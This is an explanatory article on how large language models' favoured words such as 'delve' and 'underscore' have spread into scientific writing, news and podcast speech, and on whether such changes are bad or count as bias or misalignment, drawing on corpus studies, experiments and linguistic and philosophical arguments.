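# Are AI-driven changes in human language desirable, and are they bias or misalignment?

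## What it means for an AI system to change a language

A large language model (LLM) is a computer system that developers train to predict text and then adapt to answer requests. The best-known product of this kind is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. LLMs use certain words far more often than people do, and since 2023 many of those words have become more common in scientific papers, news writing and, to a lesser extent, unscripted speech. Linguists, computer scientists and journalists disagree about whether human language is changing, whether chatbots are the cause, whether the change harms anyone, and whether the models' word choices are a defect ("bias" or "misalignment" in AI research).

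The best-known case is the verb "delve". Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, counted words in 26.7 million abstracts of scientific papers from the biomedical database PubMed. "Delves" occurred 0.21 times per million words in 2020 and 14.38 times per million in the first months of 2024. To find similar words, they listed those whose use had risen most steeply, removed any that science or world events explained ("omicron", "metaverse"), and kept the ones that ChatGPT used more than human authors did when it wrote abstracts for the same papers. This left 21 words, including "underscores", "intricate" and "showcasing". Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, quote a real abstract from 2023 that begins by "meticulously delving into the intricate web connecting" its two subjects.

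AI-associated words are words that appear much more often in models' output than in comparable human text. "Overuse" means a higher rate than in a stated body of human text, here the abstracts of 2020, whether or not the higher rate is a problem.

### How a chat model comes to have word preferences

*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) outlines the stages in which developers build a chat model. The longest stage is text prediction. At each point in an enormous collection of writing, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the word that came next gets a higher probability. The result is a base model, which can only continue text. Given half an abstract, it produces a plausible second half. Instruction tuning then trains the model further on requests paired with suitable answers, so that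 it answers a question instead of continuing it.

The next stage is learning from human feedback. Raters, usually paid by the developer or a contractor, repeatedly choose the better of two answers to the same request, and training shifts the model towards the kind of answer they choose. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* describes rating as low-paid, repetitive work that companies often send to the Global South.

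A model can learn to favour "delve" without anyone deciding that it should, because a rater who picks an answer picks all the words in it, and a slight preference for some words can add up over many thousands of comparisons. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had two versions of Meta's Llama model continue the first halves of nearly 10,000 abstracts. One was the base version, and the other had been through the later stages of training. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's continuations and 51.4 times in the other's. Both versions started from the same text, so the gap must come from the later training, though it is harder to establish how much of it comes from the raters.

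A model's "preference" for a word is therefore a rate of use, which varies between products. Karolina Rudnicka, a linguist at the University of Gdańsk, told the Reuters Institute that in texts about diabetes ChatGPT favoured "glucose" where Google's Gemini favoured "blood sugar". Rates also vary between versions. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-5 favours "delve" much less than the 2023 models did. Models also overuse words in languages other than English. When Juzek had an OpenAI model continue news sentences in 34 languages, verbs meaning "emphasise" or "highlight" were among the most overused words in 24 of them.

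### What linguists count as a change

A linguistic change has happened when "an innovation has spread and become accepted in a speech community", according to the short definition Ringe and Eska (2013) give in *Language replication and language change*. *Complex networks and human language* points out that people constantly coin and misuse words, but only a few of these innovations catch on.

*Empirical Foundations for a Theory of Language Change*, by Weinreich, Labov and Herzog, gives the classic account of the process. A change begins in an individual when they learn an alternative form. They use both forms for a while, and eventually one falls out of use. Within a community, a feature spreads through a subgroup and comes to stand for that group's values. Other groups may then adopt it, though much variation never leads to change.

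New York's "r" is the standard illustration. Into the early twentieth century most New Yorkers dropped the r in "cart" and "star". Then it began to return under the influence of General American English. The textbook chapter *Language Variation and Change* classes this as a change from above, meaning that speakers are aware of it and the new form usually comes from outside with some prestige. In the 1960s New Yorkers under forty all judged the r favourably in tests, yet most people in the city still dropped it in casual speech. Weinreich and colleagues accordingly treat the evaluation of a change (its effects on communication, and what speakers think of it) as a separate problem from how the change spreads.

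Adoption over time often traces an S: a slow start, a steep middle, a slow finish. Ghanbarnejad, Gerlach and colleagues (2014), in *Extracting information from S-curves of language change*, used the exact shape of the curve to estimate what was driving it. One of the models they worked with, the Bass model, has a simple form. If ρ is the share of people who have adopted a new form, then

dρ/dt = (a + bρ)(1 − ρ)

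where *a* is the pull of an outside source and *b* the pull of people who have already adopted it. When *a* dominates, the rise is fastest at the very beginning. When *b* dominates, little happens until there are enough adopters to copy, and the S appears. Outside pressure dominated in the case of German spelling reforms, while copying dominated for most of the English verbs that were moving from an irregular past form to a regular one. A chatbot could act through *a*, by supplying a word to millions of people directly, and then through *b*, as those people pass it on.

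"Delve" fits neither curve, because both end with the new form established. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.5 million full papers and found that "delve" was nearly absent before 2023, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025, while "underscore" and "establish" kept climbing. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) shows the same split between "delve" and "underscore" in abstracts from the publisher MDPI. On the linguists' definition, "delve" looks like a passing fashion, and "underscore" is the better candidate for a lasting change.

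These changes are in how often people use certain words, and "delve" meant the same thing in 2024 as it did in 2020. A language can also change in meaning, as when "prompt" became the ordinary name for what a person types into a chatbot, or in grammar, as when a verb acquires a regular past tense. A change in style is harder to separate from a change in frequency, because it consists partly of many small changes in frequency happening together. Kobak and colleagues sorted by hand the words that had become abnormally common in PubMed abstracts. During the pandemic, these words were about content ("respiratory", "remdesivir"), but in 2024 nearly all were style words, mostly verbs, which could appear in a paper on any subject. Plain words such as "good" and "happen" have meanwhile become less common in the papers Bekkerman and colleagues studied.

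The overall change in vocabulary is modest, but a reader could well notice it. Bekkerman and colleagues tested 14,484 common English words and found that 1,066 of them, about 7 per cent, had shifted. They call the shift negligible because the papers they studied contain tens of millions of distinct words, but that comparison seems to understate the change. English has far fewer ordinary words than that, so most of the total must be names, technical strings and errors.

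### Words a model wrote and words a person picked up

The word "underscore" can become more common through tool use or through uptake. In tool use, a model puts the word in a text by writing or editing it, as when a researcher asks a chatbot to polish a draft and keeps its change of "show" to "underscore". In uptake, a person uses the word unaided because of earlier exposure to it. The same researcher might type "underscore" in an email of her own six months later, when she would not have done so otherwise. Uptake can also be indirect, since a colleague who has never used a chatbot may pick up the word from her papers. Hiromu Yakura, who led the study of spoken English, began it after he noticed himself saying "delve" more, as he recalls in Scientific American's *ChatGPT Is Changing the Words We Use in Conversation*.

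Written text rarely shows whether a person or a model chose the wording. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) calls this human-authorship indeterminacy, and it is a serious problem for a discipline that has mostly studied written language. It also affects estimates of how much scientists use chatbots. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) estimate that 89 per cent of biomedical papers showed such signs by the end of 2025. They projected word frequencies from 2018–2022 forward and attributed the excess to models. For instance, the word "these" appeared in half of all abstracts in December 2025, against an expected third.

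But if authors have started to use the words on their own, the projection is too low, and the method wrongly counts some of this use as tool use. Holzwarth and colleagues accept this, but add that some writers now avoid the telltale words, which leads the method to undercount tool use. They also believe that changes in people's own vocabulary are smaller and slower than the effect of direct editing. They are probably right. In surveys, researchers report similarly heavy use of chatbots for writing, and Anderson and colleagues found a much gentler rise in unscripted podcasts, where nobody can paste in a model's sentence, than in scientific abstracts.

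Using AI tools does not by itself change anyone's vocabulary, and if every author stopped using them tomorrow, much of the new wording would presumably disappear. But a kind of writing such as the scientific abstract exists largely in its published examples, and students learn from reading them. If editors and readers accept "underscore" in paper after paper, the word has arguably spread and become accepted in that kind of writing, whether a person or an AI tool chose it. Tool use also exposes people to the new wording, which they have to encounter before they can adopt it.

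### Four questions that run together

Public discussion tends to go straight from word counts to a verdict. The Scientific American article begins with the rise of "delve" in podcasts, then warns of a less diverse language, and ends by assuming that AI will reshape culture and questioning only how deeply. Tom Juzek complained to the Reuters Institute of "a lot of jumping to conclusions, but causality is really hard to show".

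There are four separate questions: whether the language changed, whether AI caused the change, whether the change is bad, and whether it is a fault in the model. Answering yes to one does not settle the next.

AI does not cause every recent change in word use. The word "mash" became ten times as common in PubMed abstracts between 2020 and 2024. Juzek and Ward found no obvious reason for the increase, but they left "mash" off their list of 21 words because ChatGPT is not known to overuse it. Even for the words on the list, it is hard to say what AI caused, because nearly all of them were already becoming more common before ChatGPT existed, and a model can speed up a trend that it did not start.

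AI can cause a change in language that is not bad. In an experiment by Yakura and colleagues, people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", and they tended to keep using its word after the chatbot was gone. The words were assigned at random, so the chatbot was the cause. It is hard to see what anybody loses by saying "mug". Someone might object to being influenced without noticing, but that is a different complaint from objecting to the word.

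A change in language can be bad even when the model is not at fault. If ten thousand job applicants each asked a chatbot to make a cover letter more formal, each might get the letter they wanted, but the employer could no longer tell the applicants apart. Something valuable would be lost, although no single answer was a mistake. Alex Mahadevan, a journalist, told the Reuters Institute that he has always used em dashes but now hesitates over each one, in case readers think a machine wrote the piece. Part of that harm comes from readers who treat a punctuation mark as proof of machine writing.

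A model can also be faulty without changing the language. A chatbot that put "delve" into every answer after its user asked it to stop would be faulty even if no person ever repeated the word.

The terms "bias" and "misalignment" are also confusing because each has a descriptive and an evaluative sense. "Bias" can mean any systematic departure of a model's output from a stated reference, or only a departure that is wrong, typically because it unfairly disadvantages or demeans a group. "Misalignment" can mean a mismatch between a model's output and what some named group prefers or expects, or a mismatch with the preferences, interests or values that the model ought to serve.

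Word counts can support the descriptive claims, but the evaluative ones need a further premise. Juzek and Ward (2025) explicitly assume that a departure from human writing is undesirable, and on that basis they call the Llama model's overuse of certain words a bias. Anderson and colleagues see a similar difficulty with "misalignment", which becomes ambiguous if the model's wording matches some people's preferences but not those of the people who use it.

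## How a model's words reach human speech

A word that a model uses unusually often has to pass through several steps to become part of how people talk. People have to meet it in a chatbot's answers or in text that a chatbot helped to write. Some of them have to imitate it, and then keep using it when no chatbot is involved. After that, the word may settle into ordinary use, or people may start to avoid it because it sounds like a machine. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (Han, 2026) describes this path, building on the linguist Salikoko Mufwene's account of language change, in which each speaker hears competing forms and selects among them. A chatbot changes how often people come across each form, but people still do the selecting, so a word can fail to spread at any step.

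### What people read

Exposure is the easiest step to show. About half of American adults now use chatbots, and 24 per cent use them every day. People also encounter models' wording without opening a chatbot. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI-writing detector on 490,000 English-language web pages that a public archive had collected between January 2021 and July 2026. In the July 2026 sample, 10 per cent of pages showed signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the figure was 35 per cent, though only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a date.

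The same study tracked 27 words and phrases that models favour, including "delve", "pivotal" and "tapestry". On pages published since ChatGPT's release, their frequency rose from 12 to 26 uses per 10,000 words between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026. Nearly all of that increase had come by early 2024. AI-written pages have kept multiplying since then, but newer models may use these words less. The use of em dashes stayed level until 2024 and has roughly doubled since.

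These figures do not separate tool use from uptake, because Bestvater and colleagues counted the words across all pages, whether a person or a model had written them. Tool use alone could account for the whole increase. Suppose that pages written by people had stayed at 12 such words per 10,000, and that a third of pages now come from AI. The AI pages would need about 54 per 10,000 to bring the average up to 26, a rate well within the range of models' writing. Counting the words only on pages that the detector classifies as human would be only a partial fix, because the detector relies partly on word choice and might flag a person who had thoroughly absorbed a chatbot's style.

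Juzek's study of news writing has the same limitation, but it covers 34 languages. For each language, Juzek took up to 100,000 news sentences from 2020 and 2021, split them in half, and had GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, write a new second half for each. Juzek then listed as AI-associated the 20 nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs that the model overused most compared with the journalists' second halves. Another 20 words, which the model and the journalists used about equally, served as a baseline. Juzek then counted how often the words on both lists appeared in about seven billion words of news from 2020–2021 and 2023–2024.

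The AI-associated words became more common in 26 of the 34 languages. The average change was +15.1 per cent, compared with −4.5 per cent for the baseline words. The change varied widely between languages, from +89 per cent in Romanian and +71 per cent in German to −30 per cent in Japanese and −33 per cent in Persian. In English it was +25.5 per cent. The average rise shrinks to 9.9 per cent when the list includes the top 50 words instead of the top 20.

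A more serious problem is that the collection consists of shuffled sentences with no record of which outlet printed them. The mix of outlets may have changed between the two periods, and Juzek cannot correct for that. The baseline words are only a partial safeguard. If the collection had taken in more business news, for instance, "innovative" would have become more common even without chatbots, while an arbitrary baseline word might not have. Juzek therefore treats the results as a correlation. They are still good evidence about exposure, because readers see the word whether the journalist adopted it or pasted it from a chatbot.

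### Imitation after one conversation

People adjust their vocabulary to whoever they are talking to, including machines. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review of research on language and perception, people adjust more when they believe their partner is a computer. The picture-guessing experiment by Yakura and colleagues tested whether the adjustment outlasts the conversation. The researchers preregistered the experiment, publishing their plan before they collected any data.

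They used 18 pairs of everyday synonyms, such as "couch" and "sofa" or "fix" and "repair", and each of the 496 participants met nine of them. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to stick to one word from each pair and never to echo the participant if they used the other. In each of 12 rounds, the participant questioned the chatbot to work out which of six pictures it had in view, and then described that picture aloud. Participants used the chatbot's word 61 per cent of the time and the alternative 17 per cent of the time. (They could also use both, or neither.)

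Participants then spent three minutes on arithmetic and pattern puzzles before describing new pictures for an imaginary future player, with no chatbot present. They still used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for the other word. Only 15 people, or 3 per cent, had spotted the pattern when asked whether they had noticed anything about the chatbot's language.

The effect is about as large as those other researchers have measured between two human speakers, so the experiment gives no reason to think that a chatbot influences people unusually strongly in any single conversation. Chatbots are unusual because a few models talk with hundreds of millions of people.

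The experiment is also limited evidence that people would pick up "delve" from a chatbot as they did "sofa". It lasted one session, so nobody knows whether participants were still saying "sofa" the next day. The researchers also picked word pairs that do not differ in formality, whereas "delve" is bookish, and a speaker might resist it because it does not sound like them. The experiment shows that people readily imitate a chatbot when the choice between two words hardly matters to them.

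### "Delve" in 824,634 podcast episodes

Researchers need unscripted speech to find out whether people use models' words unaided in ordinary life. In the July 2026 version of their study, Yakura and colleagues started from 1.4 million English-language podcast episodes published since 2017 and kept those in which at least two people took turns speaking. They then trained a program on episodes that human listeners had rated, so that it could recognise unscripted talk from its hesitations, repetitions and corrections. These filters left 824,634 episodes, or about 737,000 hours. They also had a language model check what the target words meant in context, because a raw count of "swift" would include every mention of Taylor Swift.

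A simple comparison of "delve" before and after November 2022 would not say what ChatGPT did, since the word might have become more common anyway. The researchers therefore used the synthetic control method, which economists developed for events that happen only once. To estimate what a tobacco control programme did to smoking in California, for example, one can combine other states into an artificial California that never had the programme. Here, other words stand in for other states. For "delve" in science and technology podcasts, the method works like this:

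1. For each month, calculate the share of episodes in which somebody says "delve".
2. Collect "donor" words that ChatGPT probably left alone. The researchers excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve", since people who say "delve" more may say "explore" less. They also excluded words that GPT models clearly favour or avoid. From the remainder they took the 100 words whose use had moved most like that of "delve" over the six years before ChatGPT.
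3. Find the weighted average of the donors that best reproduces the path of "delve" before the release. If *y*ₜ is the use of "delve" in month *t* (smoothed, on a logarithmic scale) and *x*ⱼₜ is the use of donor *j*, choose the weights *w*ⱼ that make Σₜ (*y*ₜ − Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*x*ⱼₜ)² as small as possible. No weight may be negative, and together they must add up to 1.
4. Carry the same weighted average forward past the release. It serves as the counterfactual, an estimate of how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT. The gap between the real figure and the counterfactual is the estimated effect.
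5. Repeat the exercise with each donor word in the place of "delve". If ordinary words often drift that far from their own counterfactuals, the gap for "delve" means little.

The donors that received the most weight were "arc", "dose", "convey" and "trauma". Their meanings are unrelated to that of "delve", as they should be, because the method needs words that have a similar history but that ChatGPT did not affect. The researchers cannot guarantee that the donors meet this second condition. If ChatGPT shifted the whole language, the gap measures only how much more it shifted "delve" than the rest.

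Between 13 and 18 months after the release, people in science and technology podcasts said "delve" about 44 per cent more often than in the counterfactual. None of the 100 donor words departed as sharply from its earlier trend. Leaving out the ten podcasts that used "delve" most made almost no difference, so a few heavy users cannot explain the rise. The table gives the gap for each kind of podcast, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

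| Podcasts | 13–18 months after release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
| General sample | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |

The early rise is clear in science and technology, borderline in education and business, and absent elsewhere. This pattern is roughly what you would expect if the word spread from the people who used chatbots most, but it also means the study has not shown a change in how English speakers in general talk.

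Other words rose along with "delve". Of the 36 words that GPT models favoured most strongly, 28 gained pace against their counterfactuals after the release, 13 of them clearly. Eight lost pace, two of them clearly. On average, the 36 words grew about 7 per cent a year faster than before, relative to their controls. The words that GPT models avoid showed no matching decline. "Underscore" lost ground in podcasts but has kept climbing in scientific papers, which is a good reason to suspect that its rise in papers owes much to people writing with AI tools.

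### A smaller study with a different verdict on "delve"

Anderson and colleagues had already looked for the same effect in a much smaller collection of 1,326 episodes (22.1 million words) from 17 science and technology podcasts, with equal numbers of episodes from each podcast before and after 2022. Of the 34 AI-associated words on their list, 20 appeared in the episodes. Together, these 20 became about 23 per cent more common, a statistically significant rise, while 87 of their synonyms barely changed in frequency on average. "Surpass" and "boast" more than doubled in frequency. "Delve" did not rise significantly, and "realm", which other researchers had listed as a typical chatbot word, fell by 18 per cent.

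The two studies disagree less about "delve" than they seem to. Anderson and colleagues measured a 47 per cent increase, close to the 44 per cent in the larger study. But people say "delve" only three or four times in a million words, so their smaller collection contained about 30 instances from before 2022 and 50 from after. That difference can easily arise by chance. Anderson and colleagues also treated 2023 to 2025 as a single period, which would average the word's rise with its later fall.

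The two studies' results differ more for some other words. "Crucial" fell by 25 per cent in the smaller study, yet it is among the clearest gains in the larger one. This may be partly because Yakura and colleagues measure how a word's trend changes, so a word that declined more slowly than its counterfactual counts as a gain even though people say it less than they used to. The make-up of the smaller collection may matter too. Anderson and colleagues balanced the number of episodes but not their length, and Lex Fridman's long interviews supplied about a fifth of the words before 2022 and nearly a third afterwards. The topics of a few programmes can also affect the results. "Align" rose by 37 per cent, perhaps because guests were talking about aligning AI with human values.

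Anderson and colleagues left open whether chatbots had caused the increase because they had no counterfactual. The newer study has one, along with a month-by-month record and more than 600 times as many episodes, so it considerably strengthens the case for a causal link. But it cannot track individual speakers to see whether the speech of those who used chatbots most also changed most, which is the kind of evidence Anderson and colleagues asked for.

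The studies agree that speech has changed much less than writing. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared the two within one group of people, using abstracts and about 1,000 recorded talks from machine learning conferences. Eight words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "crucial" and "comprehensive", became more common in both, but the rise was smaller in the talks. Even some of that rise may come from researchers preparing their talks with a chatbot's help.

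### Were the words rising already?

Nearly all of Juzek and Ward's words had already been growing more common, which suggests a rival explanation. Perhaps English speakers were coming to like these words, the raters who trained the models shared that preference, and the models passed it on. Anderson and colleagues compare the words to "touch base" and "dude", which spread quickly without AI. On this view, models at most amplify changes that were already under way.

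In writing, these words rose faster after 2022 than before, which suggests they would not have risen as much without chatbots. In the ten languages for which Juzek had news going back to 2012, words for "emphasise", "importance" and "careful" were steady or rising slowly until 2022, then climbed much faster. Matsui (2025), in *Delving Into PubMed Records*, tracked 135 suspected AI words through medical papers from 2000 to 2024, and 103 of them were far above their usual range in 2024. The pattern was similar at CHI, the main conference on how people use computers. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), which covers 44 years of its papers, reports that most features of the writing had been drifting slowly for a long time, but that word choice had stayed stable for much longer.

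All of these are written texts, so the sudden change of pace could come from people writing with AI tools. The podcasts are a better test of whether people's own habits were changing anyway. The counterfactual for each word includes its earlier trend, so a steady rise that continued would leave no gap between actual and predicted use. Yakura and colleagues also repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out in each of 28 earlier months. On average, the 36 most favoured words showed almost no change of pace at those dates, but a clear one at the real launch. The 28 test periods overlap heavily, though, so they amount to only a few independent checks.

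The rival explanation could account for a single word, because new words often spread along an S-curve and so speed up by themselves. To account for the whole pattern, dozens of words would have had to reach the steep part of their curves at about the same time, and the words ChatGPT favors most would have had to speed up most. The average change of pace among the top 10% of words by ChatGPT's preference was less than half that among the top 1%. It is hard to think of an event other than ChatGPT's release that would produce this ordering.

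Chatbots therefore seem to have done more than accompany a change that was already happening, and they may well have amplified it. If a model learned a word because people had started to like it, and then helped it spread faster, the podcasts would show the same pattern as if the model had picked the word by accident. Amplification remains a reasonable description for "delve" and most of the other words.

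### Why "delve" fell, and other words did not

In podcasts, use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then declined. In every kind of podcast, people said it less often in the last six months of the data than the counterfactual predicted. But the shortfall is statistically clear only in the general sample, where "delve" had never clearly risen. By then the counterfactual also extended more than three years beyond the period it was fitted to, so its error could be large. There is good evidence that "delve" lost its gains in science and technology podcasts, but only weak evidence that it fell below its old level.

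The fall has two likely causes. Newer models used "delve" less and less, until GPT-5 used it less than people do. Speakers may also have begun to avoid the word once it became known as a chatbot word, which happened at about the same time. Han points out that the podcast data cannot separate the two causes.

Scientific abstracts offer some evidence that writers avoid words associated with AI. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) shows that "delve" and "intricate" started to decline in abstracts after March and April 2024, when researchers publicly identified them as signs of AI writing. "Significant" and "additionally", which ChatGPT also favours but which attract less notice, kept becoming more common. Authors may only have been deleting "delve" from a chatbot's drafts, in which case the decline would be little evidence of a change in their own vocabulary. In an experiment by Juzek and Ward, participants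 seemed wary of abstracts that began with a phrase like "This article delves into", though the experiment as a whole was inconclusive.

In the podcasts, "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have kept their gains, even though GPT-5 no longer overuses most of the words that marked the earlier models. If people said these words only while chatbots kept supplying them, the words should have faded as "delve" did, though it may be too early for that. Han proposes a more direct test, which is to check whether, among words that models favour equally, those with a reputation for sounding like AI are more likely to decline in use.

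Some words that models use unusually often never catch on. Han expects this in communities with settled habits of their own, and the CHI papers contain examples. "Steadfast" never rose above about one use per 770,000 words, and "tapestry" appears only as the name of a computer system studied in 1995.

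## What could make a change in a language good or bad

Even if chatbots have made people say "delve" more often, it is an open question whether anyone should mind. Most linguists are trained to think nobody should. Academic linguistics is descriptive, which means that linguists record how people speak and write, and leave advice about how people should do so to teachers, style guides and newspaper columnists. Telling people which forms to use is called prescriptivism, and linguists tend to regard it as snobbish, historically mistaken or both.

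### The linguists' case for neutrality

In *A Web of Worries* (1996), one of her BBC Reith Lectures, the Oxford linguist Jean Aitchison starts with how old complaints about English are. A fourteenth-century monk accused the English of chattering, snarling and gnashing their teeth. In 1712 Jonathan Swift asked the Lord Treasurer for an academy to regulate the language. A manual from about 1880 forbade saying "pants" for "pantaloons", as well as wearing diamonds in the morning. If these complaints had been right, English would have been in decline for six hundred years, yet it still seems to work.

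Aitchison then argues against the reasons people give for calling change decay. Some blame laziness, but saying "bu'er" for "butter" takes considerable muscular tension. When University of Texas researchers gave student volunteers whiskey over six hours, the students' slurring did not much resemble the way sounds normally change. Others think of English as a fine old building that people should preserve, but they have never identified the year when it was complete. Still others think people catch bad usage like a disease. Aitchison grants that changes spread by contact, but says people adopt them because they want to fit in with those they admire.

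Another argument is that "progress" and "decay" make sense only if languages have a goal. The Danish linguist Otto Jespersen proposed one when he said that the best language expresses the most meaning with the simplest means. Aitchison's textbook *Language Change: Progress or Decay?*, quoted on hellog〜英語史ブログ (2018), a Japanese blog about the history of English, objects that pidgins would then rank highest. Pidgins are simplified languages that people improvise when they have none in common, and their simplicity makes them ambiguous. In Tok Pisin, spoken in Papua New Guinea, "hat" can mean hot, hard, hat or heart. Languages that are easier in one respect also seem to be harder in another. Turkish children master their word endings by the age of two but struggle with relative clauses until about five, while for children learning Serbo-Croatian it is the other way round.

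Finally, usage settles what is correct. Chaucer used multiple negatives to praise his knight, and perhaps half a billion people today would say "I don't want no onions" to mean they want none. They are correctly following the rule of their own dialect. One person's slip of the tongue does not make a new rule, but a form that a whole community has adopted cannot be a mistake in that community's language.

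This argument is sound, and it refutes the complaint that AI-associated words are bad English. But it shows only that a new form is not an error, not that it is harmless. If a community settled on an insulting name for a minority, the name would be correct usage and still harmful.

Aitchison's textbook says that change is "in no sense wrong" but may be "socially undesirable" when it stops people in a community from understanding one another. In hellog〜英語史ブログ's *#3530. 言語変化は「社会的に望ましい」方向に進んでいるのか否か?* (2018), the blogger objects that this brings back the idea of a perfect language, since a socially desirable language is surely about as hard to define as a perfect one. That objection sets too high a standard, because nobody needs a theory of the ideal language to see that something has gone wrong when half a village can no longer understand the other half.

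The sociolinguist Dave Sayers defends one new usage and attacks another in Language on the Move's *Is it ok for linguists to hate new words?* (2024). He likes the "like" in "He was like, I don't care", because it lets a speaker report the gist of a remark without vouching for the exact words. He dislikes the "so" with which executives and politicians open evasive answers, because it suggests a logical link to the question where there is none. Both forms are new and grammatical, and Sayers judges them by what people do with them. But his complaint about "so" is really about evasion, and an executive can evade a question without using the word.

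### Correct English and good advice

Geoffrey Pullum, a linguist at the University of Edinburgh, separates two ideas that linguists usually conflate. Normative statements define what is correct within a system, while prescriptive statements are instructions about what to do. In *Formalism, grammatical rules, and normativity*, Pullum (2019) explains the difference by drawing on the philosopher John Searle. Someone who moves a knight six squares straight up the board is no longer playing chess, because the rule about knights is part of what chess is. Someone who knocks over a rival in a marathon is still running a marathon, but has broken a rule about how to run one.

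Pullum thinks grammar is like the rule about knights in chess. The rule that adjectives of colour follow the noun in French defines part of French. It gives people who want to speak French a reason to put the adjective there, but it doesn't oblige anyone to speak French. *Rules of Grammar* adds that a linguist might state the rule against split infinitives only to search literature for sentences that break it. The grammarian George Curme did this, and he thought people were wrong to urge writers to avoid split infinitives.

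Pullum also remarks that chatbots write nearly flawless Standard English. So a complaint about their vocabulary has to be about style, the choice among words that the grammar allows, and a choice can only be good or bad for some purpose. The philosopher and copyeditor Malcolm Keating, in Blog of the APA's *Copyediting and Philosophy, Part 3*, reports that Pullum considers prescriptive advice respectable when it is cautious, based on evidence and meant for a particular audience. For example, a writer whose readers hate "Hopefully, it will rain" has a reason to avoid it. "Don't write 'delve', because reviewers will think a chatbot wrote your paper" is the same sort of advice, and it would stop applying as soon as reviewers no longer thought so.

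### Improving words on purpose

Some philosophers try to find and fix defects in what words mean, a project they call conceptual engineering. Cappelen (2020) argues in *Conceptual Engineering* that any word could have had a slightly different meaning, and that since nobody designed the meanings we have, it would be an amazing coincidence if they were the best available. Because what words mean affects what people can think and say, Cappelen concludes that it is worth asking whether they could mean something better.

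"Better" here depends on the purpose. Cappelen takes this idea from Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to replace vague notions with more exact ones for particular kinds of work. For example, in logic "if A then B" counts as true whenever A is false, which is convenient in a proof but would be frustrating in conversation.

Cappelen rejects the view that no meaning is ever better than another, which he calls Complete Neutrality, because if something matters to people, it is good for them to be able to think about it. This seems right, since patients would be worse off if their doctors had a single word for "cured" and "in remission".

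Deciding what a word should mean is harder. In *BERT's Conceptual Cartography*, Haket and Daniels (2024) used a language model to map how people used 24 words in recorded British conversations. People used "duty", for example, in such varied and overlapping ways that a single improved meaning would not have fitted them. In *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem*, Queloz (2022) adds that people have no reason to adopt a concept for its greater precision unless they already wanted precision, as scientists often do.

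Conceptual engineers are concerned with what words mean, whereas the changes that researchers have traced to chatbots are mostly in how often people use a word. But when people use a word less, they can also stop making the distinction it expresses. If people stop using "in remission" because a chatbot always writes "recovered", patients will no longer hear the distinction, even though it is still in the dictionary.

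### Four standards

The most obvious standard is **communicative function**. A change is good if it helps people convey their meaning more clearly, more precisely or with less effort. Jespersen's test is a version of this, but the three aims conflict. Saying "Pamela jump back" instead of "Pamela jumped back" is quicker for the speaker but leaves the listener to work out the tense. Aitchison's objection rules out ranking whole languages, but she allows that part of one language may be simpler than the same part of another, and therefore perhaps better. The standard can be used to compare such parts for a particular task and audience.

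A change can also be **unfair**, if it shifts costs or respect from some speakers to others. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs has worked out the fullest theory of linguistic justice, mainly to deal with the spread of English. Van Parijs (2020), in *Linguistic Injustice for the Sake of Greater Social Justice*, distinguishes three kinds of injustice that a dominant language can cause:

- Free riding. Native speakers of English enjoy a world language that everyone else has to spend years learning.
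- Unequal opportunities. Jobs and journals favour people who are fluent in it.
- A lack of "parity of esteem". People treat the other languages, and by extension their speakers, as inferior.

Van Parijs writes about whole languages, but the same questions apply to styles. If employers come to expect cover letters as polished as a chatbot's, applicants who write their own may be less likely to be hired. But a chatbot can also save a Korean chemist much of the time and effort of writing in English.

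The applied linguist Anna Kristina Hultgren objects that theories like this blame language for the effects of money. She argues that economic differences explain more than linguistic ones about who gets published in international journals. Van Parijs agrees that economic differences matter more, but language is still a cause. He also limits his theory. People who speak different languages need an easy way to cooperate, especially to reduce larger injustices, and this may require some unfairness to non-native speakers. In a later essay in *Linguistic Justice*, he adds that an inequality between languages need not be an injustice.

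The value of **variety** is a reason to regret any change that leaves people with fewer ways of speaking and writing, or makes those ways more alike. Aitchison defends variety on practical grounds, since a language adapts by drawing on competing forms. She compares rigid systems to the blue-footed booby, a seabird that feeds any chick in its nest and ignores any chick outside it, so a chick that falls out dies beside its parents. She also values different accents as marks of individuality. Differences in how people write can also serve as evidence. Crystal (2008), in *2b or not 2b?*, recalls the murder trial of Stuart Campbell, whose alibi relied on text messages supposedly from his fifteen-year-old niece. A comparison of their styles showed that he had written the messages himself.

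But people also need some language in common. Aitchison herself recommends a shared standard alongside local dialects where speakers cannot understand one another. Doctors use an official classification of diseases because they need to mean the same thing by a diagnosis. Variety is more valuable in some kinds of writing, such as novels, than in others, such as death certificates.

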